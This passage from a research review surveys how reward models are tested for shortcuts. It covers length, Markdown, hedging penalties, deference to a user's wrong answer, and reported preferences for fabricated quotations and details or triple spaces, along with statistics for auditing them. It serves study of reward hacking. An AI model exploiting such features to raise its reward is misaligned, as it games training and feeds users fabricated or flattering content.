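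Reward Auditor also alters both responses, or the prompt, but it can detect a weakened preference before the ranking flips. Zang and colleagues convert the score gap between the better and the worse response into a Bradley-Terry probability, which they call confidence, and measure how much it falls. On chat items, translating the responses significantly reduced the confidence of 22 of 26 reward models, replacing words with synonyms did so for 20, and lengthening the responses did so for only four. Drops in confidence were much rarer in maths and code than in chat and safety. The researchers suggest that the models may rely more on surface wording than on meaning. That is plausible, but a clumsy synonym or a bad translation can also make a response worse, so some of the drop may be justified.

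On RewardHackBench, eight reward models preferred the sound response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, but each did poorly on at least one subcategory. The 3-billion-parameter GRM-Llama-3.2 chose correctly every time when the flawed response reversed the burden of proof, but only 21% of the time when it removed a necessary caveat. The model tends to prefer answers that overstate their certainty, yet someone who saw only its average score would think it a moderately reliable judge of legal advice.

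The subcategories also show why testers should match length in tokens as well as words. Responses with made-up sources average only 6% more words than the sound ones, but case names and reporter numbers break into many tokens. In a sample of 18 pairs, counted with one model's tokenizer, the responses with made-up sources were 44 tokens longer on average, and only one pair matched to within five tokens. Of 20 pairs with missing caveats, 17 matched that closely.

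### Testing in both directions

RM-Bench labels comparisons "easy" or "hard" on the assumption that reward models favour elaborate answers. The hard comparisons are easier for a model that penalises length, because the wrong answer is the longer one. High hard accuracy alone could therefore reflect a bias against long answers rather than resistance to style. Easy accuracy minus hard accuracy is more informative, since a positive result indicates a leaning towards elaborate answers and a negative result a leaning towards plain ones. The middle style is long but has no Markdown, so a tester can use it to separate the effect of length from that of Markdown.

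Reward Auditor has a similar blind spot because its tests are one-sided and flag only drops in confidence. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, lengthening the responses gave an effect size of −0.38 and adding Markdown structure gave −0.49, where negative values mean confidence rose. The suite flags neither result, although it flags many smaller effects in the other direction. The rise may be harmless, since lengthening a wrong answer can make its error more obvious. But a tester looking for shortcuts would want to know about it, and a two-sided test would have flagged it if the change was statistically significant.

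Even a two-sided test can miss opposite preferences that cancel out. If a reward model always prefers lists for technical questions and never does for personal ones, a suite with equal numbers of each will give a skew rate of 50%. Testers should therefore choose prompt types in advance and report a skew rate for each. They should also build pairs by adding the feature to some responses and removing it from others, as RATE does with its rewrites.

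### A specification

The table below combines the useful parts of these designs. Most rows vary both correctness and the feature, as the hedging test by Fein and colleagues does. The last column gives a control, which is a similar change that should not affect the score. If the control does change the score, the tester can't attribute the main result to the feature alone.

| Feature | What is varied | What is held fixed | What an unbiased model would do | Control that should show no effect |
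|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Concise and padded versions of both a right and a wrong answer | Final answer, distinct claims, layout | Prefer the right answer equally often, whichever is longer | Paraphrase of the same length |
| Formatting | Prose and Markdown, for prompts that suit a list and prompts that don't | Wording and order of points | Favour the layout that people favour for that type of prompt | Dashes in place of round bullets |
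| Confidence | Direct and hedged openings, on right and wrong answers | The answer and the number of words | Lower a right answer for a hedge and raise a wrong one | Two neutral openings of equal length |
| Agreement with the user | A right, wrong or absent suggestion in the user's message | The candidate answers | Prefer the right answer in all three cases | An opinion on an unrelated subject |
| Flattery | Praise for the user, added or removed | Advice and facts | Keep right answers above wrong ones, whichever contains the praise | Two neutral sentences of equal length |
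| Citations | A real relevant source, an invented one or none | The argument and the number of tokens | Never rank the invented source above no source | A different citation style for the real source |
| Repetition | A point made once or three times | The set of claims | Give no bonus for the repeats | A new order for independent sentences |
| Answer layout | A boxed answer or one under a heading, on right and wrong solutions | Working and final answer | Prefer the right solution under either layout | The same change of font in both |
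| Surface noise | Typing errors or spacing in both responses | Meaning and number of errors | Keep the same ranking | The unchanged pair, scored again |

The row on agreement keeps the candidate answers fixed to avoid a problem in the reward-lens detector. For sycophancy, Nadaf compares an honest correction with flattering agreement on a false claim. Both models he tested strongly favoured the correction, but they may have been penalising either the flattery or just the falsehood.

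A suite also needs rules for rejecting pairs. Reviewers for RewardHackBench could accept, revise or reject each pair. They checked that the question was realistic, that the sound response was correct, and that the other response was fluent and had one main flaw, with no obvious defects such as bad grammar. Without such rules, a reward model could pass a pair by detecting bad grammar rather than the flaw under test.

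### What each score measures

Most of the scores start from the gap for a single counterfactual pair:

g = r(x, response with the feature) − r(x, response without it)

The skew rate is the share of pairs in which g is positive. The mean score gap is the average of g. Cohen's d, in the paired form that Nadaf and Zang and colleagues use, divides an average difference by its standard deviation across pairs:

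d = mean(g) / sd(g)

Zang and colleagues apply the formula to changes in confidence instead of raw gaps.

These scores can disagree. If five pairs had gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and −4.0, the skew rate would be 80%, which suggests that the reward model favors the feature. But the mean gap would be −0.6 and d about −0.3, which suggests the opposite. The disagreement comes from the large penalty in the fifth pair, so the tester should read that pair. The scoring also needs a rule for ties. RewardHackBench counts a tie as a failure, which is reasonable when one response is clearly better, but a skew rate should count each tie as half or report ties separately.

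Disagreement with the human majority is the share of pairs in which the reward model's choice differs from that of most human judges. Comparing skew rates can't replace this measure, because if the reward model and the judges each pick the longer response in half of the pairs, they may agree on every pair or on none. The difference between the two rates gives only the minimum disagreement. For length, Bharadwaj and colleagues found rates of 60.1% and 33.7%, which imply disagreement on at least 26.4% of pairs if both rates cover the same pairs.

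Raw gaps are also hard to compare across reward models because each model has its own scale. Nadaf measured the gap between the preferred and the rejected response on 200 pairs about helpfulness. Its average size was 6.4 for a Skywork model and 0.08 for ArmoRM. A gap of 0.05 from extra length would be under 1% of the usual helpfulness gap for the Skywork model but over 60% of it for ArmoRM. Dividing the mean gap by the model's typical gap on pairs with a clear difference in quality makes it comparable across models, if they all score the same pairs.

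Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the skew rate and d (computed on raw gaps) unchanged, so these too are comparable in that sense. But d mostly measures consistency. A bonus of 0.01 that varies by 0.002 from pair to pair gives a d of 5, even if it is far too small to affect which response wins. Confidence has the opposite weakness of flattening large gaps. The same two-unit loss lowers confidence by about one percentage point when the gap falls from 6.4 to 4.4, but by 38 points when it falls from 2 to 0.

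The raw mean gap is still worth reporting for each model, because the effect of a bonus during reinforcement learning depends on its size relative to β.

### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose a reward model prefers the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs. The standard error of that share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.049, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. It runs from about 50% to 70%, so the result is compatible with almost no preference and with a strong one. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes

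n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 370 pairs

Small tests also miss real effects. If the true skew rate is 60%, a test with 100 pairs will distinguish it from 50% only about half the time. With about 200 pairs, that rises to four times in five.

Many published results rest on fewer pairs. RewardHackBench has 70 test pairs on missing caveats. GRM-Llama-3.2 prefers the sound answer in 21% of them, with an interval of roughly 12% to 31%, so it clearly does worse than chance (50%). Liu, Bo and colleagues also call FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM's 40% on the same pairs a severe failure, but its interval runs from about 29% to 51%. A score of 40% is poor for a model that should prefer the sound answer nearly every time, but it doesn't establish that the model does worse than chance.

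These calculations assume independent pairs, but RM-Bench's nine comparisons per prompt reuse the same six responses, so they provide much less information than nine separate prompts would. A bootstrap accounts for this by repeatedly resampling whole prompts with replacement, recalculating the score each time, and taking the range of the middle 95% of scores.

The reward-lens detector shows how unreliable effect sizes are with very few pairs. It comes with three pairs for length, two each for confidence, formatting and sycophancy, and one for repetition. On sycophancy, it gives a d of −5.82 for the Skywork model and −11.92 for ArmoRM. A d of 0.8 is conventionally considered large, but with two pairs d depends mainly on how close the two gaps happen to be. Gaps of −0.5 and −0.6 give a d of about −7.8, while gaps of −0.1 and −1.0, which have the same mean, give about −0.9. Repetition has only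 one pair and therefore no spread, so the detector divides by zero and reports an infinite effect.

Reward Auditor uses a permutation test, which shows how little evidence a few pairs provide. If the feature had no systematic effect, each pair's difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The tester therefore flips the signs at random B times and counts the number c of results at least as extreme as the real one. The p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1). Two pairs have only four possible patterns of signs, so the p-value can't fall much below one in four, however large d is. Even a one-sided test needs at least five pairs to get below 5%. The test doesn't require normally distributed differences, which is useful because Zang and colleagues found that theirs often weren't.

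Nadaf calls the default pairs "diagnostic, not statistical", describes the infinities as artefacts, and recommends at least 30 pairs per feature with bootstrap intervals. Thirty pairs would reveal a very strong bias, but a skew rate near 50% would still have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

### Many tests at once

RewardHackBench tests eight reward models on 13 subcategories, which gives 104 results. If a tester ran 100 tests at the 5% level on models with no biases, about five would come out significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be over 99%. Dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) prevents most false alarms but also misses many real effects.

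Audits more often aim to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of L tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k / L, and flags the first k. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.041 and 0.045, with the other four above 0.2. A plain 5% threshold flags six, and Bonferroni, at 0.005, flags two. Benjamini-Hochberg flags four, because the fourth p-value, 0.018, is below its threshold of 0.020. The fifth, 0.041, is above its threshold of 0.025, and no later p-value meets its own.

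Zang and colleagues adapt the procedure to groups of tests. They divide each test's threshold by the estimated probability that its perturbation has no effect, so a test with an estimate of 0.5 gets double the usual threshold. This helps if real effects are concentrated in one group, and they seem to be concentrated among changes to the responses rather than the prompts. They mark 107 of the 260 tests in their chat audit as significant, far more than the 13 or so that would pass a plain 5% threshold by chance if no perturbation had any effect.

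Individual entries are harder to interpret. The audit marks an effect of 0.109 as significant for one model but not an effect of 0.192 for another. The test statistic is d × √N, so with the same number of pairs the larger effect should normally have the smaller p-value. The models might have had different thresholds or different numbers of pairs. Even the number of chat prompts in RM-Bench is uncertain, since Liu, Yao and colleagues give it as 129 in one place and 183 in another. Publishing the number of pairs, the unadjusted p-value and the adjusted decision for every test would let readers resolve such cases.

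Correcting for multiple tests also can't help if the tester writes dozens of versions of a probe and reports only the one that worked. It is safer to look for suspicious features in one set of pairs, then fix the feature, direction and threshold before confirming them on a fresh set.

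## Which shortcuts do current reward models reward?

Length is the shortcut that has been tested the longest. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) trained a language model with a reward based only on answer length. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), this reproduced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning from human preferences gave over supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers. Longer answers could therefore account for most of the apparent gain in quality.

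The bias toward length probably starts with the people who label the data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that raters often find complex answers hard to evaluate and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. The bias was also widespread. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that when Huang and colleagues corrected the scores of 33 reward models for length, the models' average result on RewardBench rose by 3.11. If the models had been using length mainly as a reliable sign of quality, the correction should have lowered the average.

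### Length in newer reward models

Developers have since tried to train out the preference for length. Fein and colleagues ran their GSM8K test on the older DeBERTa-based model and four newer ones, three from Skywork's second generation of reward models and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The first two result columns show how often each model scored a right answer above the same wrong one, first when the right answer was concise and then when it was padded. The other columns give the correlation between length and score, first across all responses in RewardBench 2 and then among 64 responses to the same prompt. These prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and from GSM8K.

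| Reward model | Concise right answer wins | Padded right answer wins | Correlation, RewardBench 2 | Correlation within prompts, AlpacaEval | Correlation within prompts, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
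| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |

Padding the right answer raised the DeBERTa-based model's accuracy from about 50% to 84%, but lowered the accuracy of all four newer models. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, so on at least a quarter of the questions, it scored the right answer above the wrong one only when the right answer was concise.

Fein and colleagues describe this as overcorrection. The drops are statistically significant, but they could occur either because the models penalise length or because they are worse at evaluating a solution within a long text. None of the four newer models falls below 50% on the padded answers, so none scores the wrong answer higher most of the time. The GSM8K correlations also show little sign of a general penalty for length, although ordinary attempts at a problem probably vary less in length than the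 padded versions did.

On general instructions, the three Skywork models still slightly favour longer answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B slightly favours shorter ones, even though its correlation between length and score across RewardBench 2 is clearly positive. That correlation pools different prompts, so it partly reflects which prompts get long answers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026) reports a similar rank correlation of 0.34 on preference pairs for the reward model its experiments started from, but this doesn't establish the cause either.

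Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the effect of length in answers to short chat questions, and their four reward models tended to prefer the longer version. Those models were trained on an earlier Skywork data collection, so the GSM8K result may differ because of newer training or because of the different kind of question. Running both groups of models on both sets of pairs would help separate the two explanations.

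People chose the longer version much less often, so a modest penalty for length is reasonable when the extra words add nothing. The penalty is a fault when it outweighs correctness, as it may have on GSM8K.

A benchmark can make such a fault hard to notice. *UNMASK* (2026) searches labelled data for surface features that predict the labels, and it found that length and heavy formatting predict rejection in the Focus subset of RewardBench 2. A reward model that penalised long, heavily formatted answers regardless of quality would gain accuracy on that subset, and its developer could mistake the gain for better judgement.

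### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four more features in the same way as length. The table below gives the averages for their four reward models. Its last column is a calculation added here for comparison. If reward models choose the version with more of a feature at rate m, people choose it at rate h, and the two choices are unrelated, they will disagree on this share of pairs:

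m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)

| Feature | Reward models choose it | People choose it | Actual disagreement | Disagreement if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 26–44% | 53% |
| List-like structure | 89.5% | About as often | 13–15% | 19% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% | 49% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Over 50% | Unknown |
| Flattery | Somewhat less often than people | About 50% | 40.6% | About 50% |

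The range for length is an inference from the other rates and the overall average of 39.4%.

Structure has by far the lowest disagreement, but this is weak evidence that reward models judge it well. Reward models and people both chose the structured version nearly every time, so they would have agreed on about 81% of pairs even if their choices had been unrelated. People did not prefer the structured version in only about ten of the 100 pairs, which is too few to tell whether the reward models can identify questions that call for prose.

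Other tests, such as RM-Bench's hard comparisons, focus on cases where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. When Liu, Bo and colleagues ran these comparisons on eight reward models, seven scored between 17% and 33% on the chat items, well below chance. The eighth, a Skywork model with 3 billion parameters, scored 55%. The error in a chat answer is often a single wrong word, so a model that misses it can use little except style to choose between the answers.

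*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach with human votes, building a style-conflict test from Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. Five reward models agreed with the human choice in 32.8% of pairs on average. Agreement was 20.3% for RM-Mistral-7B and 50.7% for InternLM2-7B. The test deliberately selects difficult pairs, so these figures don't measure how often the models err in general. But four of the five did worse than guessing, including a second-generation Skywork model at 22.9%. Related Skywork models lost accuracy when Fein and colleagues padded correct answers to maths problems, so whatever causes that loss evidently doesn't stop a model in this family from favouring the wrong style in chat.

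The reward models had no overall preference for jargon. They chose the technical version slightly less than half the time, while human raters chose it in only about one pair in five. The models predicted the raters' choices no better than chance, disagreeing with them on more than half of the pairs.

The raters may have been the wrong audience, though. They were members of the public in the United States and Britain, recruited through a survey site, while the rewriting instruction asked for terminology suited to "a technically proficient audience". A specialist might have preferred some of the versions these raters rejected. The only information the reward models had about the reader was a one-sentence question.

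Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness with questions about research on language processing, and three of them judged the pairs because the subject needed expertise. These three agreed with one another more than the raters of any other feature (85.7%, against 71.9% for length). But they knew what the study was about, so independent experts would have been a better choice.

The pairs may also mix vagueness with layout. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the specific answer is continuous prose, while the vague one is a series of headed points such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". The same reward models chose list-like answers 89.5% of the time, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness could be due to the list format. Giving both versions the same layout would show how much.

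Reward models tended to choose the version with more of a given feature (an average correlation of +0.36 across the five features), while people slightly favoured the version with less (−0.12). These correlations come from the same pairs as the percentages, so they are not independent evidence of the disagreement.

### Flattery and agreement with a mistaken user

To test flattery, Bharadwaj and colleagues generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques. The flattering version of each answer validated the user's view and echoed the user's language, though the rewriting instruction warned against excessive flattery. The reward models chose this version a little less often than people did. Three general-purpose language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the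 time. Replacing a reward model with a language model as judge could therefore introduce a strong preference for flattery.

A reward model can also pick up such a preference from a language model's judgements. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores a response as a weighted sum of behaviours listed in a rubric. The paper fits the weights to the preferences of Gemma, a family of open models from Google, guided by the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Sycophancy received a positive weight, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. A fitted weight is weaker evidence than a counterfactual pair, since flattering answers may also have been better in ways that the rubric doesn't cover.

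Agreeing with a user about a matter of taste is less harmful than agreeing with a factual error. Fein and colleagues tested agreement on factual questions by adding a suggested answer to the user's message. They used questions from GSM8K, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (general knowledge with plausible wrong answers) and BIG-bench (varied reasoning tasks). The table gives each model's results on the questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion. It also includes results from the hedging and answer position tests described below.

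| Reward model | Gives in to a wrong suggestion | Keeps the right answer after a right suggestion | Loss from hedging the right answer | Spread across positions, GSM8K | Spread across positions, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 9.4 points | 27.7 points | 15.0 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 30.6 points | 17.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 23.1 points | 7.8 points | 2.0 points |
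| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 22.6 points | 10.8 points | 5.3 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 27.1 points | 7.6 points | 0.8 points |

When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched away from the right one in 24% to 63% of cases. The two highest rates probably have different causes. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always kept the right answer when the user suggested it, but switched away from it in 58% of cases when the user suggested a wrong one, which looks like deference. The DeBERTa-based model often switched away from the right answer even when the user had just suggested it, so much of its 63% rate may come from sensitivity to any change in the prompt.

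The filter for questions that a model can answer correctly also lets through lucky guesses, since a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. Weaker models make more of these guesses, which may partly explain why four of the five models followed wrong suggestions most often on GSM8K. The candidate responses give only a final answer, so a reward model has no working to check. Skywork-Llama-8B followed 51.0% of wrong suggestions on GSM8K but only 11.7% on PlausibleQA.

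Deference can also help. On questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B had got wrong, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer in 70% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the range was 27% to 50%. Whether deference does more harm than good overall therefore depends on how often users are right when the model is wrong. Deference is clearly a fault when the model had already identified the right answer without a lucky guess.

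### Hedges and confident tone

When Fein and colleagues added a hedge to right answers, the five reward models' accuracy at scoring them above wrong ones fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The DeBERTa-based model's accuracy fell least, but it was already close to chance (50%) without the hedge.

Skywork-Llama-8B had the best score on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues tested it. On GSM8K questions, it scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time, far less often than guessing would. Unlike the padding result, this can't be explained just by the model failing to tell right answers from wrong ones. Hedging affected its scores more than correctness did.

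When both answers are wrong, a reward model should prefer the hedged one. Skywork-Llama-8B did so in 0.7% of GSM8K pairs and in no more than 10% of pairs on any of the four datasets. The penalty for hedging depends on the subject as well as the model. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged wrong answer in 62.6% of PlausibleQA pairs but only 5.6% of GSM8K pairs.

Even on questions they got wrong, the three Skywork models scored the direct version of the right answer above its hedged version in 79% to 100% of cases. Rewarding directness is sensible if a model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but on these questions the models evidently couldn't.

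In the confidence-rating test, a well-calibrated reward model would prefer high ratings on questions it gets right and low ratings on questions it gets wrong. The rank correlation between the preferred rating and correctness was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and practically zero for the DeBERTa-based model.

Results from legal questions are similar. On RewardHackBench pairs where the flawed response omits a caveat, Liu, Bo and colleagues found that the eight reward models they tested preferred the sound response 21% to 77% of the time. In the two subcategories where the flawed response agrees with the user too readily, the range was 51% to 99%. Most of the models are thus better at detecting undue agreement than a missing caveat, at least in legal answers. Because the wording and subject differ from those in the hedging test, the penalty is less likely to depend on one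 particular phrase.

### Answer position and writing style

To measure the effect of answer position, Fein and colleagues tested each model on each dataset with the correct option in each of four positions, then took the standard deviation of the four accuracies. Their summary gives a range of 2% to 28% for these deviations, but their detailed results go as low as 0.8 points. The DeBERTa-based model, which strongly favours the last option, has the largest deviations.

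The newer models favour the first option over the last, mainly on maths. When the options were written out in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, compared with 1.8 points on MMLU and none on BIG-bench. This may be because reward models rely on position when they have little other information, as when a response to a maths problem gives only the final answer. If so, the bias would matter less where responses include their reasoning. Developers also rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions, so the test doesn't closely resemble ordinary use.

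To study writing style, Fein and colleagues used 4,800 responses that 24 language models wrote to real users' prompts, rather than constructing pairs. They measured how typical each response was of each of ten language models, and correlated each of these ten measures with the scores from the five reward models.

For each reward model, the average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how responses rank. Some individual correlations were larger, up to 0.37 between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All five reward models, including those built on Llama and DeBERTa, gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so a bias toward text from the same model family can't be the whole explanation.

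Better writing could explain the correlation just as well as a style bias. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may assign higher probability to good answers than the other models do, and a sound reward model would then show the same correlation. The three Skywork models gave lower scores to text typical of Llama 2, an older family whose answers may have been worse, while the DeBERTa-based model gave it higher scores. Separating style from quality would require scoring the same content written in several models' styles. The evidence for a style bias is therefore weaker than the evidence for a penalty on hedging.

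### Where the studies agree

The most consistent finding is that reward models penalize expressed doubt. All five that Fein and colleagues tested did so, and none of the eight in RewardHackBench reliably preferred the answer that kept its caveat. The next most consistent is a preference for elaborate formatting, which nearly every reward model in three separate studies showed in chat, even when the more elaborate answer was worse. All five models tested for deference to a mistaken user showed it, though to very different degrees.

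The effects of length and position differ in direction between reward models. Padding helps a right answer with one model, which prefers the last position, and hurts it with four others, which prefer the first. The effect of length can also change direction within a single model from one kind of question to another. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model favours long answers and subtract a fixed amount for each word, because for some models and questions that would make an existing error worse.

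Results for flattery depend on how the test defines it. Reward models favored polite validation no more than people did, but they often rewarded agreement with a user's wrong answer. A single "sycophancy" score would hide this difference.

Larger models did better on only some measures. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and Skywork-Qwen-8B share a training procedure, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of size. Wrong suggestions misled the larger model about half as often, and hedging reduced its accuracy by 23 points, compared with 31 for the smaller model, but it lost slightly more accuracy to padding. In RewardHackBench, Skywork's 3-billion-parameter model had a higher average than InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter one.

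The studies are less independent than they seem because they tested many of the same models. All four of Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models were trained on one version of the Skywork preference data, and every other study that tested several recent models included some from the Skywork or GRM families. A quirk of that data could appear in each study and look like a general property of reward models. The InternLM2 models provide a partial check. They also did badly on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons, scoring 24% and 29%, but the 20-billion-parameter version had the best result of all on missing caveats.

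### Models and tasks not yet tested

All of these are open-weight models, and the largest has 27 billion parameters. The companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish the reward models they train with, so outsiders can't run the tests on them. Those companies may have removed some of these biases, or their models may have others.

Even the newest tests use older reward models. *BiasReducer*, from September 2026, tests five models from 2024 and 2025. The sycophancy result from the same month concerns a reward model that the researchers fitted for their own study. The published measurements therefore give at most a list of features to check in reward models released in the second half of 2026.

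Most of Fein and colleagues' tests use questions with one checkable answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues cover open-ended questions, but only single-turn ones in English, with 100 pairs per feature. They note that longer conversations might be especially useful for studying sycophancy, since a user can repeat a mistaken claim and a policy has more than one chance to agree with it.

The tests also do not cover process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the finished response. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites work that found a strong bias towards longer steps in these models. A test that only pads finished answers could miss this bias, because a solution can have long steps and still be short overall.

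## How can shortcuts that nobody listed be found?

A test suite measures only the features its designers thought to include. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time, prefers text with three spaces between words. Few people would think to check for this preference, and ordinary tests of surface noise would also miss it because they change the spacing in both responses. The paper's method is one of several that search for shortcuts without starting from a list.

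### Proposing biases in words

The method runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as workplace emails or requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, because preferences can vary by topic. For each topic, it goes through these steps:

1. Six open language models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and proposes features that might explain the differences. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores and ask what the low-scoring answers have in common, so that the language model looks for faults in answers the reward model actually liked. They don't mention reward models, in case it simply recites known biases.
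3. Another language model adds each proposed feature to existing answers, changing as little else as possible, and the reward model scores the results.
4. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better version in each pair.
5. The method keeps the most promising candidates, asks a language model for four variations of each, and returns to step 3.

After five rounds of testing, the finalists face new prompts and rewriters from three different companies.

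The search measures each candidate feature A in two ways. R(A) is the mean score gap between responses with and without A, and J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the response with A, counting a tie as half. A is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. The search favours candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.

This definition is narrower than the usual idea of a shortcut because it also requires the judge to prefer the original answer. Ending answers to Python questions with "Hope this helps!" raised their scores by about 0.9. The phrase is a shortcut in the usual sense, but it doesn't meet this definition because the judge had no preference either way.

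### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

The search produced 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics. On unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 candidates were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows 6 of the 17, with the range across the three rewriters.

| Added feature | Topic | Change in score | Judge prefers the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
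| Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| Claim to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | −0.17 to +2.08 | 11–55% |
| "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.88 to +0.96 | 50% |

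The search reached the triple spaces through two variations that the reward model penalised. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling mistakes, which lowered the score. The next variation was doubled words, which lowered the score more. The one after that was extra spaces, which raised it by 0.91. A search that dropped every candidate with a negative effect would have abandoned this line before reaching the spaces.

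Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The effect ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. The average is only 0.07, so a test that pooled the topics would have shown almost no effect.

The invented quotations show how a proposed description can be too narrow. In one example, a user asks whether a newspaper published a correction, and the original answer says it can't provide such information. The rewritten answer adds that the editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", said "That's false." Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they wrote their own description covering any specific, plausible but false details. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, about twice as much as adding quotations did, and the judge preferred the answers with these details in only 16% of pairs.

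Some of the ten significant results are weaker than they look, because the test checks the reward model and the judge separately. Each must show an effect with at least two of the three rewriters, but not necessarily the same two. For the encouragement to gather evidence, the reward model favoured the versions by GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, while the judge disfavoured those by GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Only GPT-5-mini's pairs showed both effects. The same is true of another of the ten, in which an answer to an unethical request describes the mistakes that get people caught.

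The method also compares each rewrite with the original, without RATE's second rewrite to cancel out any polish that the rewriter adds. Three rewriters help only if they don't all add the same polish. The added polish is unlikely to matter for triple spaces, but it could for a feature such as added clarifications in brackets.

### Explaining one pair at a time

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a small language model to explain why the reward model scored one answer in a single pair higher than the other. The small model first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o, then proposes explanations for 4,000 more pairs. Each explanation, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it," is specific enough to test with a small edit.

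A rewriter adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. He and colleagues train the explainer on the results so that it produces passing explanations more often.

After this training, 38% to 48% of explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. For GPT-4o, which had no training for the task, 35% to 38% passed. The tests don't account for the size of each change, so about 25% would pass if every edit moved the score up or down at random. Most explanations fail even when the explainer has trained on the reward model's feedback, so a plausible explanation shouldn't count as a finding until someone has tested it.

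Even an explanation that passes can identify the wrong feature. One prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer is muddled and implies that cattle have wings. The proposed explanation was that the reward model favours answering directly before giving context. The rewriter therefore put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of that answer, and the score rose by 2.7. But the edit also made the answer more clearly correct, which probably accounts for part of the rise. When the rewriter moved the direct statement later in the higher-scoring answer, which remained correct, the score fell by only 1.3, a change that directness may explain.

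To look for shortcuts, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human label for that pair. GPT-5.5 then grouped what was left into six shortcuts:

- padding that repeats the same content
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
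- more assertive wording, such as "you should expect" for "you can expect"
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence"

The last is interesting because reward models usually penalise expressed doubt. An invented percentage may make an answer seem careful without incurring that penalty.

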